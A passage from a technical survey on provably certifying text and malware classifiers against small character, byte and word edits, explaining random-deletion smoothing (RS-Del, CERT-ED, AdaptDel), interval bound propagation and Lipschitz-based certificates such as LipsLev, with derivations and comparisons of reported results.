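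Some character edits remain difficult even after a model has trained on them. After Alajmi and colleagues trained AraBERT on altered tweets, its accuracy on tweets with added vowel marks rose from 2% to only about 23%. The same training raised its accuracy on paraphrases from 14% to 52%.

Khan and P trained Laya on typos, capital letters, Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces, then attacked it with Unicode tricks that its training had not included, such as full-width letters and hidden joining characters. The training reduced the share of correct answers lost to these tricks by only 3.7 points, from about 35% for a model trained on the same number of extra unaltered texts. A program that converted unusual characters to standard forms before the model read them cut the losses from 34.9% to 1.5%, without reducing accuracy on ordinary text. Khan and P wrote that program knowing which kinds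 of trick the test would contain. An earlier program, based only on the alterations used in training, cut the losses to 23.7%.

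## How can random deletion prove that no small edit changes the answer?

Random deletion gives a proof because it often removes the attacker's edits. RS-Del, the 2023 defence by Huang and colleagues, classifies thousands of randomly shortened copies of an input and returns the most common answer. An edit can affect only the copies in which it survives, so if a large enough majority of copies give the same answer, a few edits cannot change the result. On one collection of Windows programs, RS-Del certified that no combination of 137 byte edits could change the answer for the typical file.

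### Voting on shortened copies

RS-Del is a form of randomised smoothing, a technique first developed for images. The defender takes an existing model, called the base classifier, and makes many copies of the input with random noise added. The base classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. The method uses only the base classifier's answers, so it works with any kind of model.

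Letters and bytes are discrete, so RS-Del can't add a little noise to them. Instead, it deletes each unit independently with probability p and keeps the rest in order. With p = 0.6, "this film has a special place in my heart" might become "film special in heart" or "this a place my". Ordinary classifiers usually perform poorly on such fragments, so the defender trains the base classifier on randomly shortened examples.

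Let μ be the probability that the base classifier gives a random copy the winning label. The only facts about the model that the proof uses are μ and p, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system and has unlimited computing power.

### The proof for substitutions

Suppose an attacker substitutes r units of x to make x′. Toss a coin for each position to decide whether to delete it, and use the same tosses for both sequences. With probability pʳ, the tosses delete all r altered positions. What remains of x is then identical to what remains of x′, and the base classifier gives both the same label. The labels can differ only in the other cases, which have a total probability of 1 − pʳ. The winning label's share of the vote for x′ is therefore at least

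μ − (1 − pʳ).

For example, let p = 0.9 and μ = 0.8. Three substitutions are all deleted with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so they can lower the winning share by at most 0.271, to 0.529, which is still a majority. Four substitutions could lower it to 0.456, so the certificate covers only three.

Only the proof needs the coin tosses to be shared. In practice, the smoothed classifier is never given the original and the altered input together, but its vote shares for each input are the same whether or not the tosses are shared.

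### Insertions and deletions

When the attacker inserts or deletes units, the positions of x and x′ no longer match. The proof then relies on a common subsequence, a string that can be produced from either sequence by deletions alone, and the longest one gives the best result. For "heart" and "earth" it is "eart". In either word, RS-Del deletes the "h" with probability p and randomly deletes letters from the remaining "eart". The two words are two edits apart, but the winning share can fall by no more than 1 − p, as it would for a single substitution.

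In general, let a be the number of units of x outside the common subsequence, and b the number of units of x′ outside it. Let q be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a random copy of the common subsequence. The bound follows in two steps:

1. RS-Del deletes all a extra units of x with probability pᵃ. The remaining cases add at most 1 − pᵃ to the winning share, so μ ≤ pᵃq + 1 − pᵃ.
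2. RS-Del deletes all b extra units of x′ with probability pᵇ, so the winning label's share for x′ is at least pᵇq.

Together, these show that the share for x′ is at least

p^(b−a) × (μ − 1 + pᵃ).

If the attacker makes s substitutions, i insertions and d deletions, the untouched units form a common subsequence that leaves out a = s + d units of the original and b = s + i units of the edited version. For a total of r edits, the bound is lowest when all are substitutions, because a substitution increases both a and b, while an insertion or deletion increases only one of them. The bound for r substitutions therefore holds for any mixture of r edits, so a method that only deletes units can protect against all three kinds of edit.

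### From the vote to the radius

With two possible labels, the answer stays the same as long as the winning label keeps a majority. Setting μ − 1 + pʳ to at least one half and solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − μ) / log p ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Since μ cannot exceed 1, the radius cannot exceed log 0.5 / log p. Beyond that number of edits, the chance of deleting them all is below one half, and even a unanimous vote proves nothing.

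The table compares this ceiling with Huang and colleagues' results on the first of their two collections of Windows programs. The base classifier is MalConv, the neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and the unit is a byte.

| Deletion probability p | Highest possible radius | Median certified radius | Accuracy on unaltered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | – | – | 98.9% |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
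| 95% | 13 | 13 | 97.8% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The median is at or just below the ceiling in every row, so the defender largely sets the radius by choosing p. A radius of 137 mainly indicates that the vote on a file was almost unanimous. Two files with the same radius may differ greatly in how many edits it would take to fool the detector.

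### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Calculating μ exactly would mean classifying every possible shortened copy, and a sequence of n units has 2ⁿ sets of units that could remain after deletion. RS-Del instead estimates μ from a sample. It classifies 1,000 random copies to find the most common label, then 4,000 new ones to estimate that label's share. Reusing the first sample would overstate the share, because a label can be the most common in a sample partly by chance.

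RS-Del uses a lower confidence bound in the formula instead of the observed share. This bound is a cautious estimate that exceeds the true μ at most 5% of the time. If all 4,000 copies get the same label, the standard exact method gives a bound of 0.99925. With p = 99.5%, the formula gives 137.98, which rounds down to 137. The median program in the table therefore received the largest radius that 4,000 copies can prove, and the missing byte is due to estimating μ from a sample.

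If the lower confidence bound is below one half, the system abstains. This happened for 0.2% of the programs at p = 99.5% and 3.4% at p = 99.9%.

Each certificate thus holds with 95% confidence. The defender can raise the confidence by accepting a smaller radius or using more copies. The proof concerns the vote over all possible copies, but the system in use takes only a random sample of 1,000. After 137 edits, the winning label may have only just over half of the full vote, so the sample could favour the other label by chance.

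### Results on malware

At p = 99.5%, the detector classified 91% of the programs correctly with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes for each. It needed only 5,000 classifications per file. The median radius was 0.0555% of a file's size, which implies that a typical file is about 250 KB and a shortened copy keeps about 1,200 bytes.

The detector may work with surprisingly little of a file because it relies on features that survive deletion, such as the file's length or how often each byte occurs. Huang and colleagues suggest this explanation, and it fits the results better than their other suggestion, that the copies together cover almost the whole file even at p = 99.9%. At that rate, 1,000 copies miss about 37% of the bytes because the copies overlap. The base classifier also labels each copy separately, so a near-unanimous vote requires almost every copy to be sufficient on its own.

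Smoothing reduced accuracy more on the second collection, which came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% at p = 97% and to 86.9% at p = 99%. At a median radius of 68 bytes, the accuracy loss was 12 percentage points on these files, compared with less than one on the first collection.

The defender can enlarge the radius for malicious files by lowering the share of votes needed to call a file malicious. If the system does so whenever at least 5% of a file's copies get that label, an attacker has to bring the share below 5% instead of below half. For a required share v, the radius is log(1 + v − μ) / log p, so at p = 99.5%, lowering v from 50% to 5% raises the ceiling from 138 to 597. In the experiment, the median radius rose from 137 to 578 for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 for harmless ones. With false alarms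 held at 0.5%, the detector missed about 7% of the malware in both cases. This is a good tradeoff for a malware detector because attackers rarely want a harmless file flagged.

### Attackers who can only insert

The radius also grows if the attacker can make only certain kinds of edit. Many malware authors find it easier to add bytes than to remove them, so a defender may want to know whether a file labelled harmless could be malware with bytes inserted.

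Suppose at least half of the votes on the original file were for "malicious" and the attacker then inserted r bytes. RS-Del deletes all the inserted bytes with probability pʳ, so at least pʳ/2 of the votes on the received file must be for "malicious". At p = 99.5% and r = 1,000, that is 0.33%, or about 13 votes in 4,000. If all 4,000 votes are for "harmless", the defender can rule out such an original with 95% confidence. The same reasoning works for up to 1,297 insertions, while the general formula covers only 137 edits of any kind.

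### Attacks beyond the certified radius

Many published attacks change far more bytes than a radius of 137 or even 1,297 covers. Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del against the five attacks on MalConv described earlier, running one of them both with and without access to the network's internals. In four of these six tests, the attack changed far more bytes than RS-Del could certify. They used p = 97%, for which the radius cannot exceed 22 bytes, so the attack that changed a median of 58 bytes in an obsolete part of the header was also outside the certificate, although it failed against both detectors.

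Three attacks regularly succeeded. The table gives their success rates when they had direct access to the detector they were attacking.

| Kind of change | First collection: undefended | First collection: RS-Del | VirusTotal files: undefended | VirusTotal files: RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving code within the file | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Overwriting unused bytes | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
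| Appending content from harmless programs | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

Smoothing helped in four of the six comparisons and made the attack more successful in the other two. A detector that votes on random fragments is naturally vulnerable to appended content. If an attacker adds 2 MB to a 250 KB program, almost nine-tenths of the bytes that survive deletion come from the added content.

RS-Del did better against files that had been altered to fool the undefended network. Of these, files with moved code evaded it less than 1% of the time, and files with overwritten bytes less than 3%. Files with appended content still evaded it almost every time.

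### Adapting the method to text

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, applied random deletion to text, with a word as the unit. They also changed the formula for the radius, because a text classifier often has more than two labels and the winning one may get less than half of the votes. Let μ₁ be the winning label's share and μ₂ the runner-up's. An attacker with r edits can lower μ₁ by at most 1 − pʳ and raise μ₂ by at most the same amount. The winner therefore stays ahead if the gap between them is at least 2(1 − pʳ), which gives

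r = ⌊ log(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2) / log p ⌋.

With two labels, the new formula is the same as the RS-Del formula. With more labels, it can certify inputs on which RS-Del would abstain. For example, if a news item gets 45% of the votes for "sport" and no other topic gets more than 15%, it certifies one edit at p = 90%.

A certificate that counts word edits also covers character edits. One character edit causes at most two word edits, so a radius of six word edits covers any three character edits, or any six that don't add or remove a space.

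The main alternative was RanMASK, a 2023 method by Zeng and colleagues that replaces random words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them. Masking preserves a text's length, so a masked copy of a nine-word sentence can never match a masked copy of a ten-word one. The proof requires the two copies to match, so RanMASK can certify only substitutions.

Deletion gives a slightly better bound than RanMASK even for substitutions, if p and μ are the same. RanMASK masks a fixed share of the words, which makes it a little less likely to hide every altered one. If it masks eight words of a ten-word text, it hides two given words with probability 28/45, or about 62%. Deleting each word independently with p = 80% removes both with probability 64%.

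### Comparing certificates by the number of inputs they cover

A radius of 6 covers more texts for CERT-ED than for RanMASK, because CERT-ED also allows insertions and deletions. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the methods by how many texts each certificate covers, assuming that the attacker can use 50,265 words. They calculated the exact count for RanMASK and a lower bound for CERT-ED, which is about a tenth of the true count. The last two columns of the table give the median count as a power of ten, so 12.25 means 10^12.25 texts.

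| Dataset (average words) | Accuracy: undefended | Accuracy: RanMASK | Accuracy: CERT-ED | Median radius: RanMASK | Median radius: CERT-ED | Texts covered: RanMASK | Texts covered: CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, news topics (38) | 94.8% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 | 12.25 | 12.65 |
| IMDB, film reviews (231) | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 | 14.02 | 14.49 |
| SpamAssassin, email (228) | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 | 37.49 | 38.66 |
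| LUN, unreliable news (270) | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 | 34.51 | 37.94 |
| SatNews, satirical news (385) | 94.2% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 | 47.09 | 54.76 |

CERT-ED covered more texts on all five datasets and was more accurate on the four with longer texts. On SatNews, it covered up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK at the same accuracy. An advantage of 10¹⁰ amounts to only between one and two extra edits, because each extra edit lets the attacker choose another position and any of 50,265 words to put there, which multiplies the count by a few million. Most of the texts counted are also nonsense, because they contain words chosen without regard to the sentence around them.

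At p = 90%, the radius can't exceed 6. Spam and unreliable news reached this limit, but film reviews reached only 2 and lost about five points of accuracy. A review's verdict can depend on a single word such as "not", which random deletion usually removes. Spam and unreliable news contain clues throughout the text, so a tenth of the words is often enough. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in tasks such as sentiment analysis. A larger radius would therefore be a fault for reviews whose verdict depends on a single word.

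### Attacks on smoothed text classifiers

Huang and colleagues also ran five attacks on each dataset, once directly against the smoothed models and once by reusing texts that had fooled the undefended model. CERT-ED was more accurate under attack than RanMASK in 38 of the 50 comparisons. Its gain over the undefended model was sometimes large. On film reviews, TextFooler, which replaces words with others of similar meaning, left the undefended model with 8% accuracy and CERT-ED with 54%.

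CERT-ED did worst against attacks that insert words, even though its certificate covers insertions and RanMASK's does not. CLARE, an attack that can insert as well as replace words, left CERT-ED with 67.9% accuracy on AG-News and RanMASK with 77.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to speed. Every attack had ten minutes, and CERT-ED processes queries faster because its copies are shorter, so CLARE made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a test with equal numbers of queries. The time limit also makes some results uninformative. On SatNews, every CLARE attack on either smoothed model ran out of time and counted as a failure.

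### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion probability suits texts of average length best. At p = 90%, a 30-word message keeps about three words, which may be too few to classify. A 1,000-word review keeps about 100, which may be more than the classifier needs. AdaptDel, the 2025 successor to CERT-ED, therefore makes the deletion probability depend on the number of words n:

p(n) = max(p₀, 1 − k/n).

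Here k is roughly the number of words to keep, and p₀ is a minimum deletion probability that prevents short texts from having a radius of zero. For film reviews, Huang and colleagues used k = 23 and p₀ = 90%. A 1,000-word review then loses 97.7% of its words, which raises its maximum possible radius from 6 to about 29.

The variable rate complicates the proof. An attacker who inserts a word also changes the deletion probability, so a given set of surviving words is no longer equally likely in the original and the altered text. Huang and colleagues bound the effect by finding which copies would have to carry the winning label for its share to fall the most. This depends only on how many words survive in each copy, so they can identify those copies by going through them all in order of length. The program then tests a radius of 1, 2, 3 and so on, checking every combination of insertions, deletions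 and substitutions, until it finds a combination that could change the answer. The check is quick because it doesn't run the model again.

A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts the training texts into groups by length and searches for the number of words to keep in each group. It looks for the largest radius at which the share of texts that are both certified and correctly classified stays above a chosen minimum. The table gives the mean certified radius, with accuracy on unaltered texts in brackets, and corrects the names of two datasets that are wrong in the published version.

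| Dataset | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 0.75 (58.6%) | 0.99 (57.0%) | 0.77 (56.2%) |
| IMDB | 2.35 (88.3%) | 2.86 (88.0%) | 2.77 (88.1%) |
| SpamAssassin | 5.03 (97.8%) | 6.25 (97.7%) | 12.35 (96.9%) |
| LUN | 4.94 (98.2%) | 5.65 (97.9%) | 10.69 (95.1%) |

Huang and colleagues report that their methods increased the mean radius by over 50% on average. Most of that increase comes from AdaptDel+ on spam and unreliable news, where the radius more than doubled. The simpler AdaptDel increased it by 14% to 32%. They also report that the number of texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, equivalent to about five extra edits.

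Part of the improvement comes from deleting more words overall, not from matching the deletion rate to the text's length. When Huang and colleagues raised AdaptDel's minimum deletion probability to 95%, its mean radius on spam rose to 11.58, close to AdaptDel+'s, and its accuracy was 97.7%.

The larger certificates did not make the models more resistant to actual attacks. On 200 film reviews, TextFooler reduced AdaptDel's accuracy to 48.5% and CERT-ED's to 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues explain that they chose the deletion rates to improve the worst case a proof must cover, and that published attacks may never reach that case.

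They also acknowledge that edit distance is "a syntactic surrogate for attacks that preserve semantic similarity". In other words, the certificate counts changed words because nobody knows how to certify a model against every text with the same meaning.

### Reducing the cost

Smoothing is slow because every certificate needs thousands of classifications. Certifying one film review took 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED and 1.8 seconds with AdaptDel+, which makes shorter copies. RanMASK took 13.3 seconds because masking does not shorten the text. Certifying the first collection of malware at p = 95% took 65 hours, while the undefended network classified the same files in five minutes. LipsLev, a method for certain convolutional networks, avoids this delay because it does not use sampling.

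Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, keep the smoothing but replace most of the sampling with a quick test, such as whether the model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold using a sample of ordinary, unlabelled inputs. The full method certified 70.1% of ImageNet photographs, using 1,950 model runs per certificate. The quick test certified 56.1% with a single run, although choosing the label still took another 50.

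The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. A normal certificate applies to a single input, whereas the quick test guarantees only that, on average over many inputs, at most 5% will have their answer changed by an attack and still be approved. These failures may be concentrated in one class or kind of input. An attacker who can choose which malware or spam to start from could look for those inputs, so the average offers less protection against such an attacker than against one who starts from random inputs.

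### Other kinds of noise and other units

Some recent work smooths text by replacing words instead of deleting them. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tested this on a model that reads both text and images. Accuracy fell from 100% to 75.7% when random tokens replaced 10% of the text, and to 3.8% when they replaced half. It was still 88.8% when they replaced half of the tokens appended to the text and left the original text unchanged. CERT-ED still classified 88% of film reviews correctly after deleting 90% of the words. The tasks and models differ, but replacement may do more harm because a random word adds false information, while a deletion only removes some of the true information.

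*CluCERT* (2025) reduces the damage by replacing words with others of similar meaning. A proof against insertions requires overlap between texts of different lengths, which one-for-one replacement cannot provide because, like masking, it preserves the number of words.

Random deletion is also used outside text and malware. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) apply it to research on how neural networks work inside. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular ability, such as recognising crocodiles. Researchers find it by running the network on a set of examples, but adding or removing a few examples can change the result. Anani and colleagues treat the set as a sequence whose units are whole examples. They repeatedly delete examples at random, search for the circuit again each time, and keep only the components that appear in more than a fraction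 τ of the resulting circuits.

The radius is the RS-Del formula with τ in place of μ. If p = 90% and τ = 95%, the radius is 5, which covers any five additions, removals or replacements of examples. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components than those found in the usual way and were up to 56% more accurate. Within the radius, the formula guarantees that a kept component would still appear in at least half of the results. This is slightly weaker than the paper's claim that every decision to keep a component stays the same, because a component that appears in between half and 95% of the results would count as undecided.

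## Can robustness to edits be proved without random sampling?

A defender can prove some robustness to edits without random sampling, but so far only for small networks with low accuracy. The defender calculates how far the permitted edits could move the model's scores, instead of classifying thousands of shortened copies. The certificate applies to the model itself rather than to a vote over altered copies, and it involves no sampling error.

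### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a network's input with a range, then works out the range of every number that depends on it. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y lies between 0 and 1, then 3x − 2y lies between 3 − 2 = 1 and 6 − 0 = 6. For a layer with weights W, offset b and inputs between l and u, the rule is

lower end = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper end = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

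where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. If the correct label's lowest possible score is still above every other label's highest, no input within the ranges can change the answer.

The method suits attacks that replace words with synonyms. In an example from Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, "movie" has the value 0.1 and "film" 0.15, so the range from 0.1 to 0.15 covers both. If ten words in a text have five options each, one calculation with ranges covers almost ten million texts.

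However, a separate range for each position cannot limit the number of edits. If the attacker may change any one letter, every position needs a range that covers the whole alphabet, and together these ranges admit every text of that length. In 2019, Po-Sen Huang and colleagues avoided this by running every text one edit away from the original through the first layers of the network and building the ranges from the results. They allowed only substitutions of letters that are close together on a keyboard, which gave at most 722 such texts for an AG-News original. Allowing all single-character edits raises the maximum to 85,686.

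Insertions and deletions are also a problem because the method needs a fixed number of positions, and these edits change that number and shift the symbols that follow.

Zhang and colleagues found a way around this for LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time and carry a list of numbers, the state, from each word to the next. Their method, ARC, covers changes that the defender specifies in advance, such as deleting "to" or "the". It fills in a table much like the one for edit distance. Each entry records which states the network could be in after a given number of original words and a given number of altered ones. If the text begins "to the movie" and the attacker deletes one of the first two words, the network has read either "to" or "the" before it reaches "movie". ARC merges the two possible states into one by giving each number in the state a range, then uses those ranges to process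 the next word.

Merging keeps the work proportional to the text's length, but it loses precision. For example, the ranges 1 to 2 and 10 to 12 merge into 1 to 12, which includes values that no altered text produces. If the attacker could insert any word, the ranges would have to cover the whole vocabulary and would be much wider.

An LSTM can still pass such a test if it learns to ignore the altered words. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes an artificial task in which the label depends only on whether the first and last words match. The trained LSTM was certified robust on all 1,000 test examples, even when the attacker could replace every word in between.

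### From a score gap to a radius

The Lipschitz approach needs only the gap between the top two scores and a number G, the most that one edit can change this gap. Since k edits can change it by at most kG, a gap of m certifies

r = ⌊ m / G ⌋

edits. For example, let the gap be 2.3 and G be 1. After two edits the gap is still at least 0.3, so the same label wins. After three it could be −0.7, so the certificate covers two edits. If m/G is exactly a whole number, the last edit could produce a tie. With more than two labels, the defender does the calculation for each rival label and keeps the smallest radius.

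The smallest valid G is the gap's Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that once a bound on this constant is known, a certificate takes a single run of the model. They warn that a large gap proves nothing without such a bound, because in an ordinary network it can vanish over a very short distance.

### Distance inside the network

LipsLev, which Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher introduced in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, applies this approach to character edits. Its network turns each character into a vector of 150 numbers. A convolutional layer then slides 100 filters along the text, each covering five or ten characters. The network sets negative results to zero, adds up each filter's results across all positions, and calculates a score for each label from the totals.

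Edit distance can compare the texts that enter this network, but not the sequences of vectors inside it. LipsLev compares those with the ERP distance, which follows the same recursion as edit distance but charges according to the size of the vectors:

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + ‖aᵢ‖, D(i, j−1) + ‖bⱼ‖, D(i−1, j−1) + ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖ }.

In ERP, deleting or inserting a vector adds its norm to the distance, and substituting one vector for another adds the norm of their difference. The sequences (3, 1, 4) and (3, 4) are at distance 1, because the smallest total comes from deleting the 1. Deleting or inserting a zero adds nothing, so (0, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 0) are at distance 0. ERP is therefore a true metric only for sequences without zero vectors.

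If each character is represented by a list of zeros with a single 1, and the norm is L∞, every edit counts as 1 and ERP equals Levenshtein distance. Under the L1 norm, which sums the absolute values, a substitution would count as 2, as in longest-common-subsequence distance.

### Multiplying the bounds

LipsLev bounds how much each step of the network can increase the distance:

- One character edit moves the sequence of vectors by at most M(E), the largest norm of any character's vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
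- A convolutional layer multiplies the distance by at most M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖, where Kⱼ holds the filters' weights for the j-th character in a window of q.
- Setting negative numbers to zero and adding up the positions do not increase the distance.
- The final step multiplies it by at most ‖w_y − w_c‖, the norm of the difference between the weights for the two labels.

The bound G is the product of these numbers. If M(E) is 1, the weights of a filter three characters wide have norms 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which sum to 2, and the last factor is 0.5, then G = 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.

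This formula is correct for substitutions, which leave every other character in place, but it can fail for insertions and deletions. For example, let "a" have the value 1 and "b" the value 0, and take a single filter of width 10 whose weights alternate between 1 and −1. Let the gap equal the total from this filter, so that the formula gives G = 10. For the 19-letter string that alternates "a" and "b" and starts and ends with "a", the gap is 50. Deleting the middle "b" puts the two halves out of step and lowers the gap to 35, so one edit changes the gap by 15, which is more than G.

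The error is in the proof for convolutional layers. It minimizes over alignments of the two sequences separately for each weight in the filter, but all the weights have to share one alignment, which can make the minimum larger. For a single layer of width 10, a bound six times as large holds. This follows from pairing windows before and after an insertion so that each pair shares as many letters as possible, which leaves one window unpaired.

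LipsLev's published certificates therefore hold for substitutions but are not proven for insertions and deletions. Most of its gaps would be too small for a certificate if G were six times as large, although a tighter valid bound may exist.

### Training for a small bound

Ordinary training gives a bound far too large to be useful. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained their network normally on the film-review sentences of SST-2, using the L2 norm. It classified 87.2% of the sentences correctly, but G was 129 and it could not certify any of them.

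They therefore divided the output of every layer by that layer's bound during training, which keeps G at or below 1. After training, the defender can divide the weights by the same numbers once, so the scaling adds no computation when the network is used. Accuracy fell to 66.6%, and predictions were certified as robust to one edit for 7.2% of the sentences.

Penalizing a large G during training worked no better. Weak penalties left almost nothing certified, while the strongest produced a network that gave nearly every sentence the same label. Certified accuracy can be high even for a useless model. A classifier that always gave the more common label would reach 55.7%, the share of sentences with that label, because no edit could change its answer.

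### Exhaustive, attacked and certified accuracy

On AG-News, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LipsLev with Charmer's attack, interval bounds and an exhaustive check of every text within one edit. The table shows the share of texts that the network classified correctly and that passed each test, averaged over three training runs with the L2 norm.

| | One edit | Two edits | Seconds per text |
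|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.80% | 74.80% | – |
| Withstood Charmer | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7.32 |
| Withstood every possible edit | 62.07% | too slow to check | 29.12 |
| Certified by LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.0097 |
| Certified by interval bounds | 29.10% | not supported | 31.54 |

The exhaustive check gives the true robustness at one edit. For 12.7% of the texts, the network was right at first but some single edit changed its answer. Charmer found nearly all of these, missing about one text in a thousand. Another 23.3% of the texts withstood every edit, but their gap was too small for LipsLev to certify them because its bound is loose.

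LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per text, roughly 3,000 times faster than the exhaustive check. Interval bounds took longer than the exhaustive check because they too run every neighbour through most of the network. The exhaustive check also gives an exact answer, so interval bounds have no practical use for this network at one edit.

The exhaustive check is impractical at two edits, so the true figure is known only to be at most 46.47%. If LipsLev's formula were valid for all edits, the figure would also be at least 13.93%. That lower bound would still be weak, because AG-News has four topics of about equal size and a classifier that always answered "sport" would be right about 25% of the time at any radius.

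On IMDB film reviews, LipsLev certified at most 31.37% at one edit, while interval bounds certified 61.50%. LipsLev did best on Fake-News, a collection of long articles, where one version of the network classified 95.9% of articles correctly. LipsLev certified 88.9% of the articles at one edit, 15.8% at six and 4.3% at ten. Under the safer bound, the articles certified at six edits would still be certified at one edit.

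Within AG-News and SST-2, longer texts were also easier to certify. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character is less likely to change the meaning of a long text. Another possible explanation is that the network adds up evidence from every position, so the gap can grow with the length of the text while the bound on one edit stays the same.

### Deeper networks, tokenisers and transformers

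All these results come from networks with one convolutional layer. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues used up to four, both ordinary and certified accuracy fell. They suspect that the training signal fades as it passes back through the scaled layers. Multiplying the layers' bounds also makes the overall bound looser, because it assumes that every layer reaches its own bound on the same input.

LipsLev takes characters as input, whereas most language models take tokens. To extend the bound to such a model, a defender would need to know the most token edits that one character edit can cause. Changing "heart" to "hesrt" can take four token edits. If each of these could change the gap by 1, a single typo could change it by 4, and a gap of 2.3 would not certify robustness to even one typo. The measurements by Tao and colleagues are averages, so they do not provide the worst case that a proof needs.

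*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* deals with the next step, from tokens to vectors. Replacing one token with another shifts one column of the table that represents the text by √2 in the L2 norm. The comparison requires both texts to have the same number of tokens, and typos often change that number.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, present another difficulty. Their attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, and calculate the weights by multiplying vectors from the same input. A product becomes more sensitive to small changes as the numbers being multiplied grow. Raising x by 0.1 changes x² by about 0.2 when x is 1, but by about 20 when x is 100. This sensitivity has no upper limit, so an attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible vectors. Real tokens come from a finite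 list, so some bound exists for texts of limited length, but it may be far too large to certify anything.

Researchers have modified attention to give it a finite Lipschitz bound. One version replaces the product of two vectors with the squared distance between them, but its bound grows with the length of the text. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained a 145-million-parameter transformer with a bound below 10, and it reached 21% accuracy on internet text. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary transformer, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. These bounds concern changes to vectors, so a certificate for character edits would still have to account for the tokeniser.

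Interval methods have made more progress with transformers, though not for edits that change the length. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification algorithm for transformers, with much tighter bounds than plain interval propagation. The method certifies against small changes to the words' vectors, which leave the number of words the same.

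The advances of 2026 mostly concern images. *LipNeXt* (2026) extended Lipschitz certificates to networks with billions of parameters by replacing attention and ordinary convolutions with layers that rotate vectors and shift them between positions, which preserves L2 distance exactly. A version with two billion parameters reached 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet photographs, and one with a billion reached 40.3%. Shifting preserves the distance between images of equal size, but this does not give a bound for a text in which an insertion has moved everything after it.

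Brau and colleagues reported in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For language models, the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents LipsLev and repeats its formula without mentioning the problem with insertions and deletions.

### Comparison with random deletion

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran RS-Del, the defence based on random deletion, on their own networks with a deletion probability of 90%. Both methods measure the radius in characters, so their radii are directly comparable. The table gives the results for the L2 versions of the networks.

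| | Accuracy without attack | Certified at one edit | Certified at two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, LipsLev | 74.80% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| AG-News, RS-Del | 48.20% | 4.60% | 0.90% |
| SST-2, LipsLev | 69.95% | 14.57% | 0.73% |
| SST-2, RS-Del | 59.17% | 22.40% | 4.86% |

RS-Del took one to two seconds per text. The comparison probably understates how well RS-Del can perform, because it used networks trained for LipsLev instead of networks trained on shortened texts.

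Random deletion does much better with a suitable model. At a deletion probability of 90%, CERT-ED classified 91.72% of AG-News texts correctly, and its median certified radius was three word edits (Huang and colleagues count misclassified texts as having a radius of zero). One character edit amounts to at most two word edits, so at least half of the texts were certified against any single character edit. The figure reported for LipsLev is 38.80%, and its accuracy on unaltered texts is much lower. In the AdaptDel paper, Huang and colleagues also describe LipsLev's accuracy and guarantees as significantly smaller than those of random deletion. Part of the difference comes from the underlying model, since CERT-ED can use a pretrained transformer and LipsLev cannot.

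The conversion from characters to words does not work for tokens. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied CERT-ED to AG-News with edits counted in tokens, and certified 84.7% of the texts at one edit and 75.2% at two. They describe these as certificates for edit distance, although their table's caption mentions only insertions. Even if the certificates cover all three kinds of edit, a radius of two tokens is too small for a typo such as "hesrt". The radius of two character edits, at which LipsLev reaches 13.93%, would cover two such typos if both are substitutions.
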